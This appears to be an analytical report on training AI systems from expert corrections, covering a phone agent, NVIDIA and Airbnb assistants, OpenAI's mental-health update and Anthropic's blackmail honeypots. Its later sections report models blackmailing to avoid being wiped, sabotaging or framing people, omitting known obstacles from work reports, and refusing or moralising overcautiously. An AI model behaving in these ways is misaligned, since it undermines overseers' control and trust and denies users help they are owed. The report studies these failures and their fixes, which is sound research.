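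The reported results don't show how much the corrections contributed. Xiaomi fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million steps, which combined the corrections with three other kinds of data, and on 4.4 million examples of reading screens. It then ran two stages of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. Xiaomi doesn't report how many of the steps were corrections or how the agent performs when trained without them. It also gives no scores for the Qwen3-VL model it started from, so the effect of the training as a whole is unknown too.

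The tests are also close to the training data. Xiaomi collected training runs in AndroidWorld's apps and in several of RealMobile's, including Weibo and Bilibili, so the scores mostly reflect new tasks in familiar apps. The coding studies likewise test agents on new bugs but not on new kinds of work. They show that training on situations the learner itself reached can help beyond the exact runs in the training set, but they don't show that an agent corrected on software bugs would be any better at other work, such as handling a spreadsheet.

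### What people could supply, and what nobody checked

The experts were models in the coding studies and in the study that covered Wikipedia searches, household chores and the command line. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could take over runs in the same way, but finishing a bug fix by hand takes far longer than writing a reply about parental leave. Asking a person for one action and a reason, as Xiaomi did, takes less time, and short takeovers might too. Nobody has compared labeling the first key error with taking over at a random step for the same amount of an expert's time.

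None of the studies tests whether the agents became worse at unrelated work, such as answering ordinary questions. Even on bug fixing, the published scores are net figures, so they don't show whether the new model fails on issues that the old one resolved.

Two results suggest that the risk is real. Lauffer and colleagues found it important to mix 1,000 of the smaller student's original training runs into its new data, a form of replay. When they trained the larger student only on its own successful runs, without expert help, its score fell sharply.

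Checking an agent for regressions takes more work than checking a chatbot, because the agent must carry out a whole task for each test. One attempt per task may not be enough. Xiaomi averaged its scores over four runs because they varied so much.

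## Company assistants at NVIDIA and Airbnb: which failures can be trained away

When a company assistant built from several models gives a bad answer, developers have to find out which step failed, and some failures don't come from a model. Two October 2025 reports from teams at NVIDIA and Airbnb show how much of the feedback on such a system can become training data.

### How NVIDIA sorted 495 complaints

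NVIDIA's assistant has about 800 users a week. Its router, originally Llama 3.1 70B, sends each question to one of seven modules, which cover company finances, IT and benefits, the intranet, holidays, cafeteria menus, staff and company policies. Another step rewrites the question as search terms.

Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the router, including the one about Canadian vacation days. They attribute about 16 more to the software rewording questions badly. For example, when an employee in the Netherlands asked when payday was, the software searched for American pay dates.

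The figure of 16 is extrapolated from the 250 complaints the team read. It implies eight rewording errors among them, although Shukla and colleagues say elsewhere that they found ten. They focused on questions to the intranet module, so the rate may differ for the other modules.

The remaining 453 complaints, or 91.5 percent, fall under "other errors", so fixing every routing and rewording error would have dealt with only about one complaint in twelve. The "other errors" include searches that missed an existing document, invented facts, wrong citations and badly composed answers, but the team doesn't give a count for each. Some of the complaints may not involve a fault in any model.

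### From a few corrections to thousands of examples

A routing correction is just the name of the right module. For the Canadian question, it replaces "Holidays" with "Policies". To find such errors, the team gave a judge model worked examples, including near misses. For instance, a question about the next company-wide day off belongs in the holidays module, but one about the vacation policy doesn't.

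Shukla and colleagues say that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77 percent. But only 32 of its 140 flags were correct, so 77 percent is also the share of flags that were false alarms. Their analysis of complaints found 26 routing errors rather than 32, and they don't explain the difference.

The team combined the 32 corrections with 729 other questions, probably ones the assistant had handled well, since exactly 729 of the 1,224 employee ratings were positive. Removing duplicates left 685 examples, about 411 for training and 274 for testing. Corrections made up at most 5 percent of the set, compared with 40 to 60 percent in Fastino Labs' system. Most of the training therefore taught a new model to copy routing decisions that already worked.

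The team had to expand the set of rewording examples much more. They chose four of the ten errors they had found and wrote better search terms for them by hand. For the Dutch question, they wrote "payday schedule netherlands" and "netherlands pay days". They then gave these examples and pages from the company intranet to a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote new questions and matching search terms. This produced about 5,000 examples, with 4,000 used for training, 500 for validation (checks during development) and 500 for the final test.

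### Faster models with similar accuracy

The team fine-tuned smaller Llama models with LoRA. The table shows how often each router chose the right module and how long it took.

| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, the original | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tuning | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt tuning | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
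| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | – |

Without tuning, the 8B model did no better than picking one of the seven modules at random. Prompt tuning, which doesn't change the model's weights, closed most of the gap with the old router, and fine-tuning closed the rest. The new router therefore improved cost and speed, but not accuracy.

The equal scores also don't show whether the corrections worked. If the team split the data at random, the test set contained about 13 of the old router's known errors. Both routers got about 11 of the 274 test questions wrong. The new router may have fixed most of the old errors and made as many new ones, or it may have repeated the old ones. Shukla and colleagues show that the new router sends the Canadian question to the policies module, but that question may have been in the training set.

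For rewording, accuracy rose from 73.8 percent with the 70B model to 77.5 percent with the fine-tuned 8B model, and the time fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. The gain is about 18 of the 500 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about two points. The 405B model wrote both the training set and the test questions, using the same four examples. The 8B model could therefore have improved just by learning the 405B model's style of search terms. A test on new complaints from employees would have been more convincing.

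Together, the two changes save about one second per question. That is useful, but the whole assistant took about 12 seconds to answer.

NVIDIA has a regression set of about 300 questions on benefits, holidays, policies and IT, with correct answers and expected sources. Before the update, an automated judge gave the assistant's answers an average of 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. Shukla and colleagues don't report a score after the update or any change in employees' ratings. They list updating models without making them forget what they had learned as future work.

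The design limits the possible damage, though, because the team replaced the router and the rewording model but left the model that writes the answers unchanged. It doesn't matter if a router becomes worse at arithmetic, as long as it still chooses the right module.

### What support staff at Airbnb recorded

Airbnb collected its feedback from people who knew the subject and were already handling the case. In the trial that Zhao and colleagues describe, 40 support workers used the system while messaging with customers in the United States. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day, and remained about as productive as colleagues who did not annotate.

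For each case, the worker saw two draft replies in random order and recorded which was better and by how much. They also said whether they would use it and why. They then marked which of the retrieved documents were relevant and added any that were missing. Each step typically took one to two minutes.

Different parts of this feedback trained different models:

| Model | What it does | Feedback used in training |
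|---|---|---|
| Search model | Finds 75 candidates among about 10,000 documents | Documents marked relevant or irrelevant, and content supplied by staff |
| Ranking model | Chooses the best eight | The same kinds of labels |
| Reply model | Writes the draft | Pairs of preferred and rejected drafts |

The reply model is a version of Mixtral trained with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply with a term that makes that reply more likely than the rejected one. This resembles the combination of losses that worked well on edited summaries in the study by Misra and colleagues, but here the preferred reply is only the better of two drafts, so it can still be wrong.

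The worker's own message to the customer would be closer to a reference reply. Zhao and colleagues describe training the search and ranking models on content written by staff, but for the reply model they mention only the preference pairs.

### Why the gains don't isolate the effect of corrections

Before the trial, annotators had labelled old and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool. Zhao and colleagues compared training on those labels with training on the live feedback. They trained on the first 90 percent of the live data and tested on the last 10 percent, which is roughly 500 cases if they split the data by case.

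| Measure | Original system | Trained on earlier labels | Trained on live feedback | Relative gain over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of relevant documents among the 75 found) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 11.7% |
| Precision (share of the top eight that are relevant) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 14.8% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 8.4% |
| Overlap with the sources staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 38.1% |
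| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 3.6% |

The gains are relative, so they look larger than the absolute changes. The 14.8 percent gain in precision means about 3.3 of the top eight documents were relevant, up from 2.9. Human judges preferred the new system's replies in 60 percent of comparisons and the old system's in 33 percent. Staff adopted 4.5 percent more of the new system's suggestions, but Zhao and colleagues don't give the adoption rates.

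Training on the earlier labels produced about half or more of the gain on most of these measures, so only the rest can be attributed to live annotation. Even that share may be overstated, because the test cases came from the same live process as the new training data, which favours models trained on that data. And when the team switched off an automated filter for unreliable annotations, recall and citation overlap were no better than with the earlier labels.

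The comparison also doesn't show how much of the better writing came from the reply model, because the search, ranking and reply models all changed together. A reply model given better documents will write better answers even without retraining. The team could have separated these effects by running the old reply model with the new search and ranking models.

The effect on replies also varied greatly with the model. When the team repeated the training with other models, Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness score rose from 0.379 to 0.606, but Llama 3.3 70B's rose only from 0.632 to 0.644, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 0.672 to 0.683. Better models seem to gain much less from this kind of feedback.

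In another experiment, training only on drafts that staff had clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation overlap from 0.123 to 0.109. Staff may like a clear, sympathetic reply even if it relies on the wrong document. When the team kept only the drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap rose to 0.137. Staff's decisions about what to send to a customer seem to have been a better signal than their choices between two texts.

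Airbnb did check whether its models kept working on older cases. Mixing earlier annotations in with new ones, a technique called replay, raised precision by 8 percent on historical cases and 4 percent on recent ones, compared with training on the new annotations alone.

Retraining took three months with the earlier labels and now takes weeks, because annotations are collected during normal work and the later steps are automated. Faster retraining lets a company repair a failure before thousands more customers run into it, but it has little to do with how well a correction generalises.

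### Which failures need a different repair

Shukla and colleagues advise developers to separate the model's failures from other failures before choosing a repair. In the case of the Canadian question, the model that wrote the reply had received documents from the holidays module, which didn't contain the answer, so it correctly replied that it had too little information. Training it to give the number of vacation days from those documents would have taught it to produce unsupported figures.

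The same wrong answer can have many causes. The assistant that told the Toronto employee 12 weeks might have failed in any of these ways:

| What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| The rewritten question left out "Toronto" | Train the rewording model |
| The search ranked the Ontario policy too low | Train the search or ranking model |
| The model had the Ontario policy but applied the American one | Train the reply model on the specialist's answer |
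| Nobody had added the Ontario policy to the collection | Add the document |
| The staff directory gave her office as Chicago | Correct the directory or the software that reads it |
| Two company documents gave different limits | Have the benefits department settle the rule |

Training can fix the behaviour in the first three cases, where the system had what it needed but used it badly. In the others, even a perfect model would have had no reliable way to find the right answer.

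A developer can often tell the difference by asking the question again with the right document and the correct employee record in the prompt. If the answer is now 60 weeks, the reply model doesn't need training, and the developer should check the steps that supply its information. If the answer is still 12, the specialist's correction is worth training on. When two benefits specialists give different answers, the company should settle its policy before anyone writes a reference reply.

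Training can put a missing fact into the weights, and the assistant might then answer the Toronto question correctly. But the fact would be outdated as soon as the company changed its leave policy, and the assistant would have no document to cite. It makes more sense to keep the policy in a document and train the model to report when a policy is missing.

Airbnb's staff could flag missing documents, including good practices that nobody had written down. In a separate experiment on about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5 percent of these flags when staff made them during the conversation, but with only 63.9 percent when staff made them afterwards. The delay made little difference for the other kinds of feedback. A team that reviews its failure log weeks later may therefore mistake a missing document for a failure of the model.

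### Fixing behaviour with an instruction

Even a failure of behaviour doesn't always call for retraining. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In its summary of their safety tests, OpenAI says they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz, 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, a model might finish a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

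The models had information about the obstacles but left it out of their reports, so corrected reports could have served as training examples. An instruction is much quicker to add, though, and easy to remove if it causes trouble. But it affects only the product that contains it, so a company that uses the same models in its own software would need to add a similar instruction and test whether it works there.

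## ChatGPT and mental health: replies written by clinicians

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 is the best-known case of experts writing replies for a chatbot to learn from. Clinicians wrote them to correct bad replies to people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, spoke of suicide or self-harm, or had come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that out of every million weekly users, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1,500 seem unusually attached to ChatGPT.

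OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months earlier, gives an example of a mistake the old model could make. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with him. OpenAI wanted it to explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest.

### What the clinicians did

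OpenAI began by writing taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad replies in each kind of conversation, and had outside experts review them. It then trained the model further, changed the product around it, measured the results and repeated the process. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety, and giving general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many wrote replies.

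In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are following him and putting thoughts in his head. The new model's reply acknowledges his fear but tells him plainly that no aircraft can insert thoughts. It then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. Unlike the benefits specialist's reply, which had to get one number right, this one also depends on its tone and the order of its parts.

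OpenAI doesn't explain how it used the clinicians' ideal replies in training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much those replies contributed. They may have been targets for supervised fine-tuning, like the benefits specialist's reply, or the preferred replies in preference pairs. They may also have been examples for an automated grader that scored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

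### Three measurements with different baselines

OpenAI measured the update in three ways.

| Kind of conversation | Bad replies in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated score on hard tests, August's GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | Bad replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) |
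| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) |

The figures for real traffic are estimates because OpenAI has to find the relevant conversations before it can judge the replies. About one message in 10,000 suggests psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all others. In a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 relevant ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small changes in method can greatly alter its numbers.

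The automated scores come from language models grading replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its safety report on the model. This puts the old model at a disadvantage, so even a new model with just as many weaknesses, but in different places, would score higher. The addendum counts a reply as passing if it contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a passing reply can still do little for the person reading it. The announcement describes the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance as compliance with "desired behaviors".

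The clinicians' ratings are the most direct evidence of quality, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. OpenAI had already reported that the August version of GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the same was true of the conversations about psychosis and mania that the clinicians judged, the October update itself cut bad replies by at most 19 percent (from 75 to 61 for every 100 that GPT-4o gave). By the automated scores, failures in this area fell by 89 percent, from 73 to 8 in every 100. The calculation is rough because the conversations differed, but the update's improvement was probably much smaller by the clinicians' ratings than by the automated scores.

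### What could explain the improvement

Besides changing the model, OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and expanded access to crisis hotlines. Rerouting can reduce the number of bad replies in real traffic even if no model improves. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65 percent fall to both the new model and additional safeguards.

Rerouting is less likely to explain the automated scores, because they compare two versions of one model. But the taxonomies guided both the training and the tests, so the model may have learned the habits that graders look for, such as mentioning a crisis line, without getting better at recognising danger. Training on material similar to the test also caused problems in Anthropic's work on blackmail.

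In the addendum's checks for regressions, scores rose in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content and fell by less than a point in the other, extremism. The score for sexual content rose from 78.5 to 91 percent, which replies about mental health are unlikely to explain. Either the training taught the model a more general caution, or OpenAI added safety training that it doesn't describe.

The only test of unrelated ability was SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. With this many questions, the second change is unlikely to be due to chance alone. These losses are small, but the addendum has no results for ordinary conversation, where most users would notice a regression.

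The improvement was also largely limited to the model OpenAI had updated, ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for GPT-5 Thinking, a related model that reasons at length before answering. On the mental health test, GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.6 percent and its November successor scored 68.4 percent, while the updated default model scored 94.4 percent.

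Even the next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, fell to 88.3 percent, doubling the share of failing replies. In a trial with real users, its replies seemed slightly better than the old model's, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result. A company that replaces its models every few months has to build the corrections into each new model and test for them again.

### When the experts disagree

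Two clinicians who judged the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would still agree half of the time.

If every reply has a correct verdict, the figures also show how often a single clinician gets it wrong. Suppose each clinician is right with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

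$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Setting this to 0.71 and 0.77 gives a $q$ of about 0.82 and 0.87. A single clinician would misjudge between one reply in eight and one in six. A majority vote of three would be right 92 to 95 percent of the time, so a team could greatly improve its labels by paying for three opinions.

But clinicians may disagree without any of them being mistaken. One may think it best to ask a distressed user directly about suicide, while another would start with a crisis line number. More votes would only show which view is more common, so the company has to choose a policy before anyone writes a reference reply, just as it would if two benefits specialists gave different leave limits.

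If OpenAI doesn't choose between clinicians' differing replies, the model learns to reproduce the disagreement. Suppose three-quarters of the reference replies for a situation open with a direct question and a quarter with a crisis line. The loss is then lowest when the model opens with the question 75 percent of the time, so users in the same situation would get one approach or the other by chance. If only one clinician writes for each situation, the model becomes less likely to give other replies that colleagues would have found just as good.

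The 71 to 77 percent figure also measures agreement on whether an existing reply is acceptable. Clinicians asked to write the best reply would rarely produce the same text. For conversations like these, a reference reply is one good example among many, and a model needs varied examples to learn what good replies have in common.

Clinicians grade replies more consistently when they check for specific features. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, reanalysed ratings in which clinicians checked replies for five features. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.73, and ranged from 0.64 for whether a reply named the danger directly to 0.82 for whether it gave a specific source of help. For OpenAI's clinicians, kappa would be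 between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rejected half of the replies. Even with a checklist, clinicians who agree that a reply includes a hotline number can disagree about whether it should.

### Long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

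A model that has gone along with a delusion for 50 messages will most naturally keep doing so. Corrected examples that stop just before the first bad reply don't prepare it to change course, which is why Xiaomi also trained its phone agent to recover after a wrong step.

OpenAI's hard tests are mostly very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so they test whether a new model can recover. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a new set of long conversations, but it didn't give the old model's score on the same set.

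Better evidence comes from an independent test, *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). It used a 116-turn conversation (about 30,000 tokens) that a researcher had held with GPT-5 Instant in September 2025, shortly before the update. The researcher played a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. During the conversation, ChatGPT took on the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and helped him keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

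The team gave five models this conversation as though they had written ChatGPT's side of it, followed by a new message from the user. The messages covered 16 risky situations, such as a wish to stop taking psychiatric medication or to cut off family. For 12 of these situations, the team also tested the message after only the first 50 turns and, separately, with no earlier conversation. Trained coders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour and four kinds of safe behaviour, without knowing which model had written it.

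| Model | Risk (lower is better) | Safety (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o got much worse as the conversation grew, with its risk score rising from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. GPT-5.2 Instant, released two months after the update, became safer with more history. The conversation wasn't one of OpenAI's tests, so this is good evidence that the improvement had spread beyond those tests. It is less clear that the clinicians' replies caused the improvement, because GPT-5.2 had other new training too, and Claude did about as well without OpenAI's data.

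Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history, and used a single storyline throughout. They also tested the models through the programming interface for software developers, without the rest of ChatGPT. This helps to separate the model from measures such as rerouting, but users might see different replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compares programming and chat interfaces, notes that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people use.

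Another independent study tested ChatGPT before the update. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages with signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without them. For GPT-5, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about nine times as high for the psychotic messages. For example, if one in ten replies to the ordinary messages were inappropriate, about half of the replies to the psychotic ones would be. The odds ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 43 for the free version. Although the study appeared in March 2026, Shen and colleagues collected the replies on 28 and 29 August 2025. It therefore confirms that the old model had a serious problem, but doesn't show whether the update solved it.

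OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further training to notice warning signs that build up gradually in long conversations. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations and that ChatGPT receives only when there is a serious safety concern. Without them, a request can look harmless because the warning signs were in an earlier chat. Like the corrections in the model-editing studies, the notes are stored outside the model's weights.

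In tests of long single conversations, safe replies increased by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 50 percent increase could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. It also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

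Improvements to ChatGPT don't necessarily extend to OpenAI's other products. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports on a study that found ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, was inconsistent in showing crisis alerts to users who described specific plans to harm themselves.

### Too much caution

A model that learns to respond to distress may start to treat ordinary messages as signs of distress. For someone who used to get a straightforward answer, that is a regression, much like telling the employee in Chicago that she can take 60 weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on 14 October 2025 that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health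 issues with AI*.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) gives more detailed evidence about the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, which had done very well in the test by Nicholls and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could be preachy, refused some questions it could have answered safely, and made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It tended to write "Stop. Take a breath." When a user asked why he couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by assuring him that he wasn't broken.

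OpenAI doesn't trace these habits to the mental health training, and some clearly had other causes. For example, the model balked at calculating the path of an arrow, apparently because it treated archery as a weapons question. But it also gave reassurance suited to a person in crisis in a chat about dating, as one would expect if a correction had spread too far. The remedy would be to train the model on near misses, such as messages from people who are sad, joking or writing fiction, paired with replies that simply answer them.

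Reducing the caution seems to have made the model worse at handling conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports lower self-harm scores than for GPT-5.2 Instant on both of its tests. One of the tests, which was new, uses a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies, and measures the share of the model's messages that break no policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) repeats this test for four successive default models.

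| Percent of messages within policy | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 81.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| Self-harm | 84.2 | 97.6 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

Small differences in these scores mean little, since GPT-5.2's self-harm score was 92.0 in the March report and 97.6 in May. But GPT-5.3 scored below GPT-5.2 on self-harm in both reports and on both kinds of test, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.3 with real users.

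These scores can't detect overcaution. A model that answered every gloomy remark with a hotline number would break no policy and could score 100 percent. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, similarly criticizes OpenAI for measuring whether a reply violates its policy but not whether it helps or harms the user. The paired messages from Shen and colleagues can be used to measure both too much caution and too little, because a good model has to respond differently to the two messages in each pair.

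Overly cautious replies can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Judd and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play clients talking to OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and reveal one risk factor for suicide after another. As they revealed more, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. Good clinical practice is to encourage the person to talk, since asking about suicide doesn't plant the idea and may reduce the risk. A user might take the model's response as rejection and stop looking for help. The study didn't include ChatGPT, but a reply that gives a phone number and closes the subject would pass a test that checks only for policy violations.

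OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers refusals, so it doesn't show whether the newer model adds unwanted reassurance when it answers in full, as happened in the reply about dating in San Francisco.

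## Claude and the blackmail tests: a fix that stayed narrow

Anthropic's work on Claude is closer to a controlled experiment than OpenAI's update to ChatGPT, which combined several changes. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of the same model on different sets of good replies, then tested the copies on situations both close to and far from the training material.

Unlike the repair of a benefits assistant, these experiments used failures from invented scenarios rather than from logged conversations with users, and Claude wrote the training replies without a human expert.

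### An AI that learns it will be wiped

In the best-known scenario, an AI with instructions to serve American interests reads a company's email. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

Two other scenarios give the AI a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of the experiments, misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

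Anthropic wanted to know whether its training had accidentally encouraged this behaviour or had failed to prevent it. Anthropic now mostly blames a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which Claude had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. One sign of this is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

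### Ten thousand good examples

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them. In one, an AI that inspects damaged ships may be replaced by a rival system called NeptunAI, and in their emails, staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The model replied to each scenario, and a judge model removed every transcript with a reply that showed bad behavior. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, of good behavior.

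Training on them lowered the failure rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Choosing transcripts by their scores from the model Anthropic used to predict human preferences worked even less well.

One likely reason is that the replies contained little new. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 percent of test runs, so its own good replies were fairly probable before training, and training on probable replies produces small gradients. The filter also discarded the failures, and training on corrected versions of them might have achieved more.

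Removing bad actions from training data doesn't necessarily make the rest useful, either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that leaked confidential information more often after training on artificial transcripts of tool use. Filtering out the harmful actions did not meaningfully lower the rate of leaks.

Kutasov and colleagues then improved the replies by having the model write them with extra instructions to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model had to learn to reply this way without them. The failure rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

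The replies in the two sets read differently. In one ordinary reply, the ship inspector writes mostly about vessel safety and its own goals, and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two near the end. In one written under the extra instructions, an AI that could save itself by falsifying performance data lists its obligations, calls the comparison with its rival unfair, and plans to finish its work and object through the proper channels.

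### Advice on someone else's dilemma

The most efficient training set, "difficult advice", contained no scenarios of this kind. In it, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10 percent of the network, and attackers have begun to exploit the delay. He asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to choose a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests automating small, reversible measures and keeping human approval for anything that could cut off power.

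Nobody threatens the AI in this conversation, and the AI has no way to act. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the failure rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model's own good replies | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, replies with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
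| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not revised | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice, replies not revised | – | 19% |

The last two rows show results for versions of the advice set made with steps left out. In the full process, Claude drafted each user's question and revised it to sound more like a real person. It then wrote a reply, with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude compared the reply with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Skipping the question revision made no clear difference, but almost all of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite.

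The unrevised replies had surprisingly little effect, given that Claude had also written them under extra instructions, and such instructions had been enough to bring the rate in the similar scenarios down to 3 percent. Perhaps advice about a power grid changes Claude's own behavior only if the reply states a principle that applies to both.

### Beyond the blackmail scenarios

Anthropic also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. The models trained on similar scenarios did worse, including the one that had matched it on the honeypots. In their shorter account, Kutasov and colleagues write that training on prompts close to the test "did not improve performance" on the audit.

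The released models show the same pattern. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the released models also differed in other parts of their training.

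Outside evidence is consistent with this. For *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 new scenarios set in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each one, an agent doing routine office tasks comes across a threat to itself or its goals and an opportunity to misbehave. Unlike the original tests, these scenarios have no urgent deadlines and never state the threat or the opportunity outright. In 875 runs per model, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 61 (7.0 percent) and Sonnet 4.6 in about two (0.2 percent).

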